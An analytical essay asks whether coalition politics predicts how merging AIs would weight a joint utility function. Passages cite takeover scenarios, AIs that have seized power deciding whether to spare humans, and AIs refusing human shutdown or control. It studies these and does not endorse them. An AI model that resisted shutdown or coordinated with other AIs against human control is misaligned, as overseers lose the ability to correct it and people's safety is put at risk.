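# Limits of Human Coalition Politics as a Model for Merging AI Utility Functions

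## What coalition governments divide and what merging AIs would divide

A coalition government is a cabinet that two or more political parties run together, usually because none of them won a majority of the seats in parliament. The partners divide the ministries, and each tends to get a share close to its share of the coalition's seats. Political scientists call this regularity Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson. Some writers on advanced AI use "merger" for a more drastic partnership, in which two or more AIs replace their separate goals with one compromise goal, either by changing themselves or by building a joint successor. Nobody has observed such a merger, so predictions about how much each AI's goals would count afterwards have to rest on theory or precedent. Coalition government is an attractive precedent because parties of unequal strength have divided ministries many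 times and the results are on record.

### How a coalition government forms

Unless one party or pre-election alliance wins an absolute majority, the real bargaining starts after the election. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, the parties negotiate over cabinet seats, which party gets which portfolio (the ministry it will hold), and a common policy programme.

The Dutch procedure is a useful example, although it rests mainly on custom and unwritten constitutional law, and the written Constitution covers only its beginning and end. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Forming a new government*, the House of Representatives first appoints a mediator, the informateur, who explores which parties could govern together and drafts an agreement on the main policies. The House then appoints a formateur, who in most cases becomes prime minister. The formateur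 concludes the talks, divides the portfolios and recruits the ministers, and each minister confirms support for the coalition agreement before the King swears them in. Political scientists also use "formateur" for the party that leads the attempt to form a government and proposes the deal, which is the more useful sense here. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Duties of the formateur* bases the division of portfolios on the number of seats each parliamentary group holds. Proportionality is therefore an openly stated convention in at least one country, as well as a pattern that outsiders have noticed.

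The new cabinet must then win and keep parliament's confidence. In Luxembourg, according to its government, the prime minister presents a programme to the Chamber of Deputies, which then holds a vote of confidence. International IDEA's *Government formation and removal mechanisms* (2017) covers several variants, including the investiture vote, in which parliament approves a government at the start, and the constructive vote of no confidence, in which parliament can remove a government only by choosing its successor in the same vote. Under any of these rules, a coalition can fall before its term ends, and a partner that changes its mind can help bring it down.

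Sweden went through the whole sequence in the autumn of 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* that the Social Democrats came first in the September election with 99 of 349 seats, and that their four-party bloc had 176 seats to the right's 173. More than two months of talks within that bloc failed. The Centre Party, with 25 seats, then changed sides, and parliament approved the Moderate leader Ulf Kristersson for another term on 30 November (Xinhua, *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda*, 2026). His four parties hold only 136 seats and need other parties' votes to pass laws.

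ABP Live's *Ulf Kristersson Begins Second Term As Sweden's PM, Heads Four-Party Minority Government* counts ten ministers for the Moderates, five each for the Centre and the Christian Democrats, and four for the Liberals. Demokraatti's *Ruotsi sai uuden porvarihallituksen* (2026) gives the Moderates eleven, apparently because it includes the prime minister. On that count, the Moderates held 51 percent of the coalition's seats and received 44 percent of the cabinet posts. The Centre held 18 percent of the seats and received 20 percent of the posts, the Christian Democrats 16 and 20, and the Liberals 14 and 16. The division is close to proportional, even though the Centre had just decided which side would govern and might have been expected to demand more posts in return. However, this is only one cabinet, and counting posts misses that the Centre's leader also became deputy prime minister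 and took over the energy and business portfolio from the leader of the Christian Democrats.

The haggling can be rougher than one would expect from such figures. In Israel in November 2026, Yair Golan's Democrats froze their talks with Gadi Eisenkot's Yashar party, ostensibly because Yashar was also negotiating with Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud. Within days the two parties announced a deal. Karmel reports in *Eisenkot, Golan announce coalition deal, handing Democrats 4 ministerial posts* that the Democrats got national security, labour and welfare, communications, and culture and sports, but not the justice ministry they had campaigned for. Yashar's talks with Likud mattered because they affected the Democrats' disagreement point, bargaining theorists' term for what a party gets if no deal is reached. Without a deal, Yashar and Likud could have governed without the Democrats, and a party with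 a poor disagreement point can't demand as much.

### Utility functions, expected utility and weighted sums

Merging AIs would divide something more abstract than ministries. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes its owner prefers. An AI that cares only about paperclips might assign 10 to a world with ten paperclips and 20 to a world with twenty. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) summarises standard decision theory as holding that a rational individual chooses the option with the highest utility.

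When the AI is unsure what an option will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products to get the option's expected utility. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) gives the example of an AI that finds a locked safe and can pay a dollar to try one combination. The AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of the dollar at 2. If it is 90 percent sure of its guess, trying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2, so it tries.

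A weighted sum combines two utility functions into one. Multiply each function by a fixed number, its weight, and add:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A plan that gives the first AI 10 and the second nothing scores 6. A plan that gives each of them 7 scores 7, so an AI that maximises U chooses the second plan. Now change the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The first plan scores 8, the second still scores 7, and the second AI goes from 7 to nothing. (A weight is therefore not the same thing as a share of the proceeds.)

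People picture the compromise as a weighted sum for a mathematical reason. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. According to Harsanyi's theorem, as stated in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, when an agent acts for several parties who start from the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Parties who want a Pareto optimal policy therefore have reason to agree on a set of weights. The theorem does not determine which weights to use, and the analogy with coalition governments is an attempt to supply them.

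The condition about shared beliefs matters. In Dai's example, two AIs face the safe, each 90 percent sure of a different combination. Acting separately, each expects 2.7. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each combination a probability of 0.45, calculates that trying either one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and tries neither. Both AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

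### The merger proposal

Dai had made the proposal itself two months earlier on the SL4 mailing list, starting with ordinary firms. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the costs of getting people who act on your behalf to serve your interests and not their own.

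Dai (2008) argued in *trade or merge?* that two AIs would face the same choice, but that merging might suit them much better. They would build a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each founder would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI really will optimise the agreed function. After that, they would have no employees to watch or contracts to enforce. Dai also thought it much easier to verify an AI that both sides are building than to prove what source code an existing AI is running. If all this is right, he concluded, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent, a "singleton".

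Dai offered a second route for minds that can modify themselves, in which each member of a group agrees to rewrite itself to maximise the same combined function. Someone, perhaps a trusted third party, has to verify and enforce the rewriting. He noticed that the process might stall when only two blocs are left, since no third party would remain.

The successor differs from an ordinary promise because the AIs transfer their assets to it. A binding commitment is a promise that its maker cannot later break, even when breaking it would benefit the maker. An AI that has handed over everything has no means left to break the deal. Coalition agreements don't bind parties in this way. In May 2025 the German Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party signed a coalition agreement with the Social Democrats. Together they had 328 members of parliament, 12 more than they needed, but in the secret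 ballot the next day their candidate for chancellor, Friedrich Merz, got only 310 votes and lost. The agreement had not secured him enough votes, and he had to win a second ballot that afternoon.

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which focuses more on the consequences of merging than on how it would work. The post presents merging as one way AIs might coordinate with less effort and on a larger scale than humans can. Safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive with its rivals would therefore also have to preserve its ability to merge. An AI that lets humans shut down or alter it and its successors seemingly could not merge with one that refuses such control. Whether real AIs could merge at all is disputed, partly because they may have no explicit utility functions to combine.

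Neither post derives the weights from the parties' power. The clearest version of that idea is in a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Values handshakes*. An AI from Earth that wants paperclips meets an AI from Andromeda that wants thumbtacks. War would be wasteful and might ruin them both, and it would be pointless if both could predict the winner. So they merge into a successor that holds both sets of values "in proportion to their strength". If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 percent chance of winning, the successor pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to a treaty that gives each side half the universe, because the successor can put every resource to its best use and respond to outside threats as a single agent.

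The threat of war does not force a 60–40 split, though that split is natural. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each AI's utility is proportional to the resources it holds. Then the stronger AI expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original total from fighting, and the weaker expects 0.32. Both would do better than war under any deal that gives the stronger AI between 0.48 and 0.68 of the total, so relative power narrows the range of deals, but something else must determine the split within that range.

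### The argument from coalitions to AIs

Here the human record looks useful. Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber describe the game that Gamson examined in 1961 as one in which each player in the winning coalition receives a share of its resources proportional to the player's own contribution. Nothing in that description mentions parliaments, so it is easy to carry over to other partnerships. The argument then runs:

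1. Coalition partners contribute unequal resources to a joint enterprise, and they divide the proceeds roughly in proportion to what each contributed.
2. Merging AIs would also be partners who contribute unequal resources to a joint enterprise.
3. So merging AIs would set the weights in their compromise utility function roughly in proportion to each AI's power.

The supposed correspondence looks like this.

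| Coalition government | Merging AIs |
|---|---|
| Seats | Power, such as assets or the chance of winning a conflict |
| Portfolios | Weights |
| Coalition agreement | Compromise utility function |
| Opposition or a new election, if talks fail | War or separate existence, if talks fail |
| Voters | Nobody |
| Next election | Nothing |

The last two rows are where the trouble starts. Voters are an outside principal, someone who does not bargain but can reward or punish the bargainer afterwards, and parties negotiate in the knowledge that they will face those voters, and often one another, again. The argument goes through only if it can do without them, and it needs other premises besides:

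- Unequal contributions must themselves produce the human pattern. If parties divide proportionally because voters expect it, or because they will be bargaining again in four years, then taking away the voters and the next election may take away the pattern.
- Power must be something the AIs can measure and agree on. Anyone can count seats. Alexander has to stipulate that both AIs "know and agree on" the odds.
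- A weight must behave enough like a portfolio that a proportional division of one tells us something about the other.
- The AIs must be able to merge and make the result binding, or else the weights will last only as long as everyone still likes them.
- No other rule for setting weights may have a better claim. Caspar Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations too far apart to influence each other, argues that everyone should maximise the same "impartially weighted sum" of all the collaborators' utility functions. His setting is unusual, but it is enough to show that weighting by power is an assumption and not part of the idea of a compromise function.

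Someone could reject the argument from coalition governments and still believe its conclusion, because Alexander reasons from the odds of war and never mentions parliaments. If the argument's premises held, the coalition record would add evidence from real bargains.

### Why the weights matter

The weights would determine how much a weak partner's goals count once it no longer exists as a separate agent. Those goals might include a mild concern for humans. The economist Robin Hanson argues that humans living among far more capable robots could be like retirees in a foreign country, safe as long as the robots use the same laws to keep peace with humans as they use among themselves. Dai replied in the 2019 post that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. If so, humans would have to look to the compromise function for protection.

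In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive through an AI-run industrial expansion would probably take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach, so very slight concern for humans could be enough to stop the expansion from killing most people. He thinks it perhaps 85 percent likely that AIs that had seized power would have at least that much concern, though he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. A commenter on the notes put the likelihood at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt also lists cases where slight concern would not be enough to save people. In one, several AIs are in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, so any AI that spared humans would fall behind.

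A merger would end that race, but the AIs would then negotiate how much weight to give the concern for humans. Suppose one AI with 5 percent of the total power cares slightly about humans and its partners do not care at all. If weights are proportional to power and the AIs measure their utilities on comparable scales, the compromise function contains that concern at a twentieth of its original strength. Equal weights would preserve more of it, and a deal dictated by the strongest partner might preserve none.

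## How coalition governments actually divide ministries

In 1961, Gamson hypothesized that anyone who joins a coalition will expect the others to demand a share of the payoff proportional to the resources they bring. He did not derive this from a theory of bargaining. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law* (Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason, 2013) recounts how Eric Browne and Mark Franklin made the idea testable in 1973 by taking "resources" to mean seats in parliament. Browne and Franklin found that real governments divided ministries roughly in proportion to seats, although small parties got somewhat more than their proportional share. Political scientists have been re-estimating the relationship ever since.

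### The standard estimate

The usual test plots each party's share of the ministries against its share of the coalition's seats and fits a straight line. Under strict proportionality the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, fit the line to 308 coalition governments in 16 parliamentary democracies and get:

share of ministries = 0.068 + 0.79 × share of the coalition's seats

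A party with 10 percent of the coalition's seats can therefore expect about 15 percent of the ministries, and a party with 60 percent can expect about 54. Parties with less than 32 percent of the seats tend to get more than their proportional share of ministries (the small-party bonus), and larger parties tend to get less.

Differences in seat share account for 89 percent of the variation in shares of ministries (an R-squared of 0.89), which is very high for political science. Paul Warwick and James Druckman had found almost the same line in 2006, with an intercept of 0.069, a slope of 0.793 and the same R-squared. The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks, because these studies mostly reuse the same West European governments.

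Indivisible ministries can explain at most part of the small-party bonus. In a cabinet of fifteen, one ministry is almost 7 percent of the total, so a partner with 3 percent of the seats gets either nothing or more than double its proportional share. But Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason cite earlier work by Indridason that found the bonus too large for indivisibility to explain, even allowing for a minimum number of ministries that a party would accept. The same work found the bonus in every country it covered, so it isn't due to a few unusual countries.

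### Shares that must sum to one

The straight line is flawed because its predicted shares of ministries often don't sum to 100 percent. It adds 6.8 percentage points for every party in the government, so its predictions sum to 93 percent in a two-party coalition and 106 percent in a four-party one. For the Swedish cabinet of November 2026, it predicts 47 percent of the posts for the Moderates, 21 percent for the Centre, 20 percent for the Christian Democrats and 18 percent for the Liberals, a total of 106 percent. In Martin and Vanberg's data, the predicted shares sum to less than 95 percent in 46 percent of governments and to more than 105 percent in another 31 percent.

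Researchers have usually dropped one party at random from each government before fitting the line. This avoids counting redundant information, since the last party's share follows from the others, but it doesn't make the predicted shares add up to 100%.

Martin and Vanberg instead use the isometric log-ratio transformation, which replaces shares with ratios. For every party except the largest, they divide its seat share by the geometric mean of its larger partners' seat shares (the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product) and take the logarithm. They do the same with ministries, then fit a line that predicts the ministry logarithms from the seat logarithms. The predictions always sum to one when converted back into shares. A slope of 1 would again mean strict proportionality. They get a slope of 0.71 and an intercept indistinguishable from zero.

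With two parties the method is easy to work by hand, because it reduces to

m₁/m₂ = (s₁/s₂)^0.71

where m stands for ministries and s for seats. Suppose the larger party has 67 percent of the coalition's seats and the smaller has 33, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Raising 2 to the power 0.71 gives about 1.64, so the predicted split of ministries is 1.64 to 1, or 62/38. If the seats split 90/10, the ratio is 9 to 1, and 9 to the power 0.71 is about 4.8, which gives 83/17. The smaller party gets 5 points more than its seat share in the first coalition and 7 points more in the second.

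With more than two parties, each party's predicted share of ministries is proportional to its seats raised to the power 0.71. In the Swedish case, this predicts shares of 43, 21, 19 and 17 percent, and the parties got 44, 20, 20 and 16. One cabinet can't validate the method, but the predicted shares at least add up to 100 percent.

The correction makes the average relationship between seats and ministries a little weaker than people thought. The old slope of 0.79 and the new slope of 0.71 are on different scales, so comparing them directly is misleading. Martin and Vanberg's approximate conversion puts the new slope at about 0.75 on the old scale. They describe this as a move from 5:4 to 4:3 proportionality, in which a 4 percent increase in a party's seat share produces a 3 percent increase in its share of ministries. The difference is also small in the two worked examples, where the old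 line's predictions, rescaled to sum to one, are about 64/36 and 84/16. (Martin and Vanberg reject rescaling as a general remedy because it changes the slope from one government to the next.)

More importantly, with the log-ratio method the slope varies across governments, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. In a 2020 study, the same two political scientists had found it effectively identical, which made Gamson's law seem to hold uniformly. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 95 percent lie between 0.46 and 0.97. For a coalition with a 2 to 1 split of seats, that range gives splits of ministries from 58/42 to 66/34. For the 90/10 coalition, it gives splits from 73/27, which is very generous to the junior partner, to 89/11, which is almost strictly proportional. Of the 308 governments, 148 have slopes significantly below the old estimate and 17 have slopes significantly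 above it.

Individual deals also deviate from their government's slope. Given the model's typical error, a 2 to 1 coalition with an average slope could easily split its ministries 53/47 or 70/30.

Martin and Vanberg support the new method with simulations in which they knew the true relationship. The straight line misestimated that relationship, most badly when one party held most of the ministries. However, they generated the simulated data from the log-ratio model, so the test favored it. The fit to real governments is better evidence. There the straight line's squared errors total 56 percent more than the log-ratio model's, though some of the log-ratio model's advantage may come from letting the slope differ between governments.

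The slope varies within countries as well as between them. Martin and Vanberg take this to mean that the circumstances of a particular negotiation matter more than a country's stable institutions. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason had earlier found that, in 14 West European countries between 1945 and 1999, divisions were closer to proportional when bargaining was more complex and uncertain. They suggest that when parties know one another's preferences and can see which coalitions are feasible, a party in a strong position can exploit it. When the situation is complicated and uncertain, a party that holds out for more risks being left out of government, so the parties fall back on proportionality as the obvious answer.

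### Whether the prime minister's party gets more

Early mathematical models of coalition bargaining predicted that the formateur, the party that makes the offer, would get more than its proportional share of ministries, because the other parties must accept or risk something worse. Many studies of postwar Western Europe found no such advantage. The prime minister's party, which is normally the successful formateur, got its proportional share or slightly less. Theorists responded by building new models that would produce this result.

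Bormann, Golder and Jang (*Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation?*) think the theorists conceded too early. Browne and Franklin's original test covered twelve West European countries and Israel, later studies reused the same twelve, and most studies since 2006 have used the same fourteen. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield had complained long before that coalition researchers were testing theories on the same data that had inspired those theories. So Bormann, Golder and Jang collected new data on three other groups of governments, all of which a parliament could remove by a vote of no confidence.

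They estimate how many percentage points of the cabinet a party gains by holding the prime ministership, compared with another party that has the same share of the coalition's seats. The third column below gives this figure. The last three columns come from a version of the test based on a model by the political scientist Gary Cox, in which part of the cabinet is divided among the parties according to their seats and part is divided equally.

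| Sample | Coalition cabinets | Gain for prime minister's party | Divided by seats | Divided equally | Extra for prime minister's party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 West European countries since the Second World War | 344 | −2 points | 76% | 25% | −1% |
| 57 other postwar democracies | 476 | +6 points | 79% | 14% | 8% |
| 22 European democracies, 1919–1939 | 285 | +13 points | 46% | 42% | 13% |
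| 26 Indian states, 1977–2019 | 111 | +9 points | 82% | 12% | 7% |

In a cabinet of twenty, a gain of 6 points equals a little over one ministry, and 13 points equals between two and three. The West European penalty is smaller, and it stops being statistically significant when Bormann and colleagues compare parties only within the same country or the same cabinet. It disappears when they add Greece, the United Kingdom and the French Fourth Republic to the usual fourteen countries.

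The most surprising figures are from the interwar period, when parties divided less than half of the cabinet in proportion to seats and almost as much equally. On these estimates, a prime minister's party with only a third of a two-party coalition's seats would have received about 49 percent of the ministries, compared with about 37 percent in postwar Western Europe. National character is unlikely to explain the difference, because much the same countries went from a large bonus to none within a few decades. When Bormann and colleagues looked only at the interwar governments of countries in the usual fourteen, the gain for the prime minister's party was 15 points.

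Bormann and colleagues could not explain why the postwar West European cases differ from the others. They compared the samples on six institutional features, including electoral rules, the number of parties and the frequency of minority governments, but none consistently set the West European cases apart.

The positive effects mostly hold when the researchers drop one party per cabinet, use log-ratios, or exclude minority governments. The Indian result is the least reliable because it rests on the fewest cabinets. Dropping one party from each cuts the estimate from around 9 points to between 2 and 6, and two of the three versions are no longer statistically significant. The paper is also still a draft. Bormann's *Research* lists it as a 2025 working paper.

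The draft agrees with the published work on the relationship between seats and ministries. Bormann and colleagues use a different log-ratio method, which Martin and Vanberg warn can give biased results when the parties change from one government to the next. Bormann and colleagues nonetheless get a slope of 0.71 for postwar Western Europe, the same as Martin and Vanberg. They get 0.72 for the other postwar democracies and 0.70 for the Indian states, but only 0.39 for interwar Europe. So, with the large exception of interwar Europe, the link between seats and ministries generalizes better than the absence of a formateur bonus.

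### Seats or pivotality

In the evidence so far, a party's contribution is measured by its seats, which may be the wrong measure. A government with a bare majority already controls every ministry, so extra seats add none. A party's contribution might instead be its ability to complete a majority.

Carroll and Cox (2007), in *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, illustrate the difference with a parliament in which party A holds 44 percent of the seats, B holds 34 and C holds 22. Suppose A and C govern together. A supplies two thirds of the coalition's seats (44 of 66 points), so Gamson's law predicts that it will get two thirds of the ministries. But no party has a majority alone, and any two have one together. Either A or C could leave to govern with B, so neither has the stronger threat. All three parties have equal pivotality, a measure of bargaining strength based on how many possible majorities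 need a party, regardless of its seat count. The standard bargaining models therefore predict that A and C will each get half the ministries on average.

Pivotality can stay the same after a large change in seat shares and shift sharply after a small one. If the parties held 49, 49 and 2 percent of the seats, they would still be equally pivotal. If one of the large parties then took 2 points from the other, it would have a majority alone, and neither of its rivals would be pivotal.

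Small parties aren't always the more pivotal ones. Imagine one party with 40 percent of the seats and three with 20 each. The large party can form a majority with any one of the others, while a small party that wants to govern without it needs both of the other small parties. Measures differ on how much stronger this makes the large party. The Banzhaf index, a common measure, counts the winning combinations that would lose their majority if a given party left. There are six for the large party and two for each small one, a ratio of 3 to 1, which would give the large party 75 percent of the ministries in a coalition with one small party. Many bargaining models instead use voting weights of 2 to 1, which would give it 67 percent. Merging AIs would have to agree on how powerful each of them is, and specialists have more than one formula for pivotality.

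Warwick and Druckman tested the two ideas against each other in their 2006 study. According to Carroll and Cox, the study found that a party's seats remained the main determinant of its share of ministries even after accounting for its voting weight. But Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason report that it also found that parties with more bargaining power than their size would suggest were substantially more likely to get more than a proportional share. In the 44/34/22 parliament, this suggests that A would get more than half the ministries in its coalition with C, but perhaps not the full two thirds.

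Simple counts of ministries ignore that some matter more than others. A strong party might accept fewer posts in exchange for finance and foreign affairs, so Warwick and Druckman weighted ministries by importance. Bormann and colleagues reviewed this and similar refinements and report that the usual West European pattern remained, with parties dividing ministries fairly proportionally and the prime minister's party tending to get slightly less than its share.

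The choice between seats and pivotality also affects whether the formateur appears to gain in Western Europe. In 2005, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues replaced seats with voting weights and reported a formateur advantage there. When Bormann and colleagues replaced seats with the Banzhaf index, the prime minister's party went from losing 2 points to gaining 10 in the usual fourteen West European countries. The cabinets were the same, apart from a few with missing data. A likely reason is that prime ministers usually come from large parties. If size itself brings ministries and the test leaves size out, some of the effect of size will look like a reward for holding the prime ministership. In the other samples the advantage is larger, at around 20 points, and it was already present when the test used seats. A more elaborate test, which included both measures and also modelled which party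 gets the prime ministership, found a positive effect even in the fourteen countries.

Warwick and Druckman concluded that the relationship between seats and ministries was "in acute need of a firm theoretical foundation". Since then, Carroll and Cox have proposed an explanation based on pacts that parties make before elections, Martin and Vanberg one based on voters who judge the deal, and Gary Cox one based on factions inside the parties. These explanations matter more for AIs than a more precise estimate of the slope would, because each relies on something that merging AIs might not have.

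### Four regularities that might transfer

The record leaves four regularities to consider:

1. **Proportionality.** Partners that contribute more get more, though somewhat less than strict proportion would give them. If this carried over, an AI with twice its partner's power would get distinctly less than twice as much from the deal.
2. **The small-party bonus.** Weak partners do better than their contribution implies. This would be good news for an AI with little power, and for anyone whose interests only that AI cares about.
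3. **A weak or variable formateur advantage.** Whoever proposes the deal gains little or nothing in postwar Western Europe and a good deal in other places. An AI that drafted the compromise utility function might therefore gain a lot by doing so, or nothing.
4. **Seats counting for more than pivotality.** The size of a party's contribution matters more than how badly the others need it. For AIs, this would mean that assets counted for more than being the indispensable partner. The direct test of this comes from postwar Western Europe, so it is the least widely checked of the four.

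Even the best supported of these is a weak basis for extrapolation. Interwar and postwar European governments had much in common, since in both periods human politicians in organised parties bargained over ministries and a parliament could remove them. Yet the share of the cabinet divided by seats differs by 30 percentage points between the two periods, the large reward for holding the prime ministership disappeared, and the researchers who documented the change do not know what caused it. Someone in 1939 who predicted the postwar division of ministries from the previous twenty years' record would have got the numbers badly wrong. Merging AIs differ from today's coalition parties far more than those parties differ from their interwar predecessors.

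## Why a share of ministries is not a weight in a utility function

The data on coalitions are shares of ministries, which anyone can count. A party with four ministries out of twenty has a fifth of the cabinet. Anyone who argues from coalitions to merged AIs has to infer the weights in a compromise utility function from such shares. But what a founder gets from a given weight depends on the units of its utility function and on how its utility changes with resources.

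### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The weighted sum rests on a theorem from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple proof about dividing fruit between two people, and it works equally well for Alexander's paperclip AI and thumbtack AI. It needs four conditions:

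- Each founder ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The merged AI does so too.
- If both founders consider one gamble at least as good as another, the merged AI agrees. If one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the merged AI. (This is the Pareto condition.)
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities.

Give each founder's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Let the merged AI's scale run from 0, where both founders get their worst, to 1, where both get their best. Now take an outcome that the paperclip AI values at a and the thumbtack AI at b, and compare two coin tosses:

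- **Together:** on heads the founders get a and b, and on tails both get their worst.
- **Separately:** on heads the paperclip AI gets a and the thumbtack AI gets its worst. On tails the thumbtack AI gets b and the paperclip AI gets its worst.

Either way, the paperclip AI has an even chance of a and an even chance of 0, so it is indifferent between the two tosses. The thumbtack AI is indifferent too, so by the Pareto condition the merged AI must be as well. Its value for (a, b) must therefore equal the sum of its values for (a, 0) and (0, b).

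The value of (a, 0) is easy to find. The paperclip AI is indifferent between a for certain and a gamble that gives it its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. The thumbtack AI gets its worst in both cases. So the merged AI values (a, 0) at a times its value for (1, 0). The same reasoning applies to b, and the result is a weighted sum:

U(a, b) = U(1, 0) × a + U(0, 1) × b

The paperclip AI's weight, U(1, 0), is the value that the merged AI assigns to complete success for paperclips and complete failure for thumbtacks. The four conditions don't determine that value, since a merged AI with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfies them as well as one with equal weights.

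Harsanyi's own version of the theorem used a weaker Pareto condition, covering only cases where everyone is indifferent. He acknowledged in a note that ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate. His proof also contained a mistake, which later authors repaired, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026). That paper derives equal weights only by adding a further condition.

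Real AIs would probably satisfy the conditions only approximately, but small violations have only small effects. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group utility function violates the Pareto conditions by up to some fixed amount, it stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. Different beliefs about probabilities are a more serious problem, because the theorem then fails.

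### The unit problem

Suppose an AI assigns 10 to one outcome and 7 to another. If it multiplies all its utilities by ten, these become 100 and 70, but it makes the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. Harsanyi pointed out that two individuals with identical preferences between gambles may have utility functions with different zero points and scales. The difference in scale matters a great deal in a weighted sum, but the difference in zero points doesn't, because adding a constant to a utility function never changes which plan has the highest sum.

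In the earlier example, the founders have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and one plan gives them 10 and 0 while another gives them 7 each. The plans score 6 and 7, so the merged AI chooses the even plan. If the founder with the larger weight multiplies its utility function by ten, the lopsided plan scores 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the even plan scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 7 = 44.8, so the merged AI chooses the lopsided plan instead. Neither founder's preferences have changed, and the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. "Weights proportional to power" therefore has no definite meaning until the founders agree on a common scale. Seats and ministries don't have this problem, because a party's share of them doesn't depend on a choice of units.

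The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism. According to *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), Sen complained that the utility numbers have no meaning beyond predicting choices between lotteries, so their sum need not be a sum of anyone's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by starting with an observer who can already measure and compare everyone's welfare. With some further assumptions, they show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of that same welfare. Their result still doesn't make the weights equal, and merging AIs would have to choose a common measure because they wouldn't start with one.

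One option is to rescale each AI's utilities so that its worst possible outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This removes any advantage from multiplying utilities by ten, but it lets outcomes that nobody expects affect the result. Suppose the paperclip AI's worst outcome is some bizarre event, and the utility gap between that event and having no paperclips is nine times the gap between no paperclips and the maximum. Ordinary decisions about paperclips then take up only a tenth of its range. In those decisions, its weight of 0.6 works like 0.06, against the thumbtack AI's 0.4, even if the bizarre event has no chance of happening. The method also can't be applied to an AI that lacks a worst or best outcome, because it has no range to rescale.

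The founders could limit each utility scale to what is at stake between them, with 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at control of all the resources. This risks counting power twice, once in the scales and again in the weights. In the earlier war example, the paperclip AI expects 48 percent of the resources without a deal and the thumbtack AI expects 32 percent. With linear utilities, the paperclip AI's scale covers 52 percentage points and the thumbtack AI's covers 68, so each point of resources raises the paperclip AI's utility more. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a point of resources for paperclips then counts almost twice as much as a point for thumbtacks, instead of one and a half times as much.

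The other main option is to measure utility in resources. One unit is what an AI gains from an extra percent of the resources, so a weight works like an exchange rate. Bizarre fears no longer matter. But if an AI gains more from its first percent than from its fiftieth, the founders have to agree on which percent to use. They also have to accept that an AI with modest needs will count for very little, which is the biggest practical difference between the two scales.

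### From weights to shares

Suppose the founders have settled on a scale and given the paperclip AI a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack AI a weight of 0.4. The merged AI has one uniform, divisible resource, and each founder's utility depends only on the part that goes to its own goal. The merged AI puts each bit wherever it adds the most weighted utility.

If both utilities are linear, each unit always adds 0.6 when it goes to paperclips and 0.4 when it goes to thumbtacks, so every unit goes to paperclips.

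If utility is the square root of resources, each extra unit adds less than the one before. With x as the paperclip AI's share, the merged AI divides resources so that 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, a split of about 69/31. With logarithmic utility, the condition becomes 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives a 60/40 split.

| Utility from an amount r of resources | Split with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Split with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
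|---|---|---|
| r (linear) | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| √r (square root) | 69/31 | 99/1 |
| log r (logarithmic) | 60/40 | 90/10 |
| −1/r (returns diminish faster still) | 55/45 | 75/25 |

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce Alexander's 60–40 mix if both AIs have logarithmic utility. But if each AI wants as many paperclips or thumbtacks as possible, as people usually imagine, the same weights produce a universe of paperclips.

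The curved cases in the table all follow one formula, in which γ measures how quickly returns diminish (½ for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/r):

x/(1 − x) = (w₁/w₂)^(1/γ)

This has the same form as the rule that Martin and Vanberg fitted to coalition governments, in which the ratio of ministries is the ratio of seats raised to the power 0.71. Two AIs with γ of about 1.4 and weights proportional to power would reproduce that rule. If one had twice the other's power, they would split their resources 62/38. The curvature of their utility functions would produce this split without any voters, future elections or small-party bonus. So if merging AIs divided things the way coalition parties do, that alone would be poor evidence that the two divisions had the same causes.

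### Cheap and expensive goals

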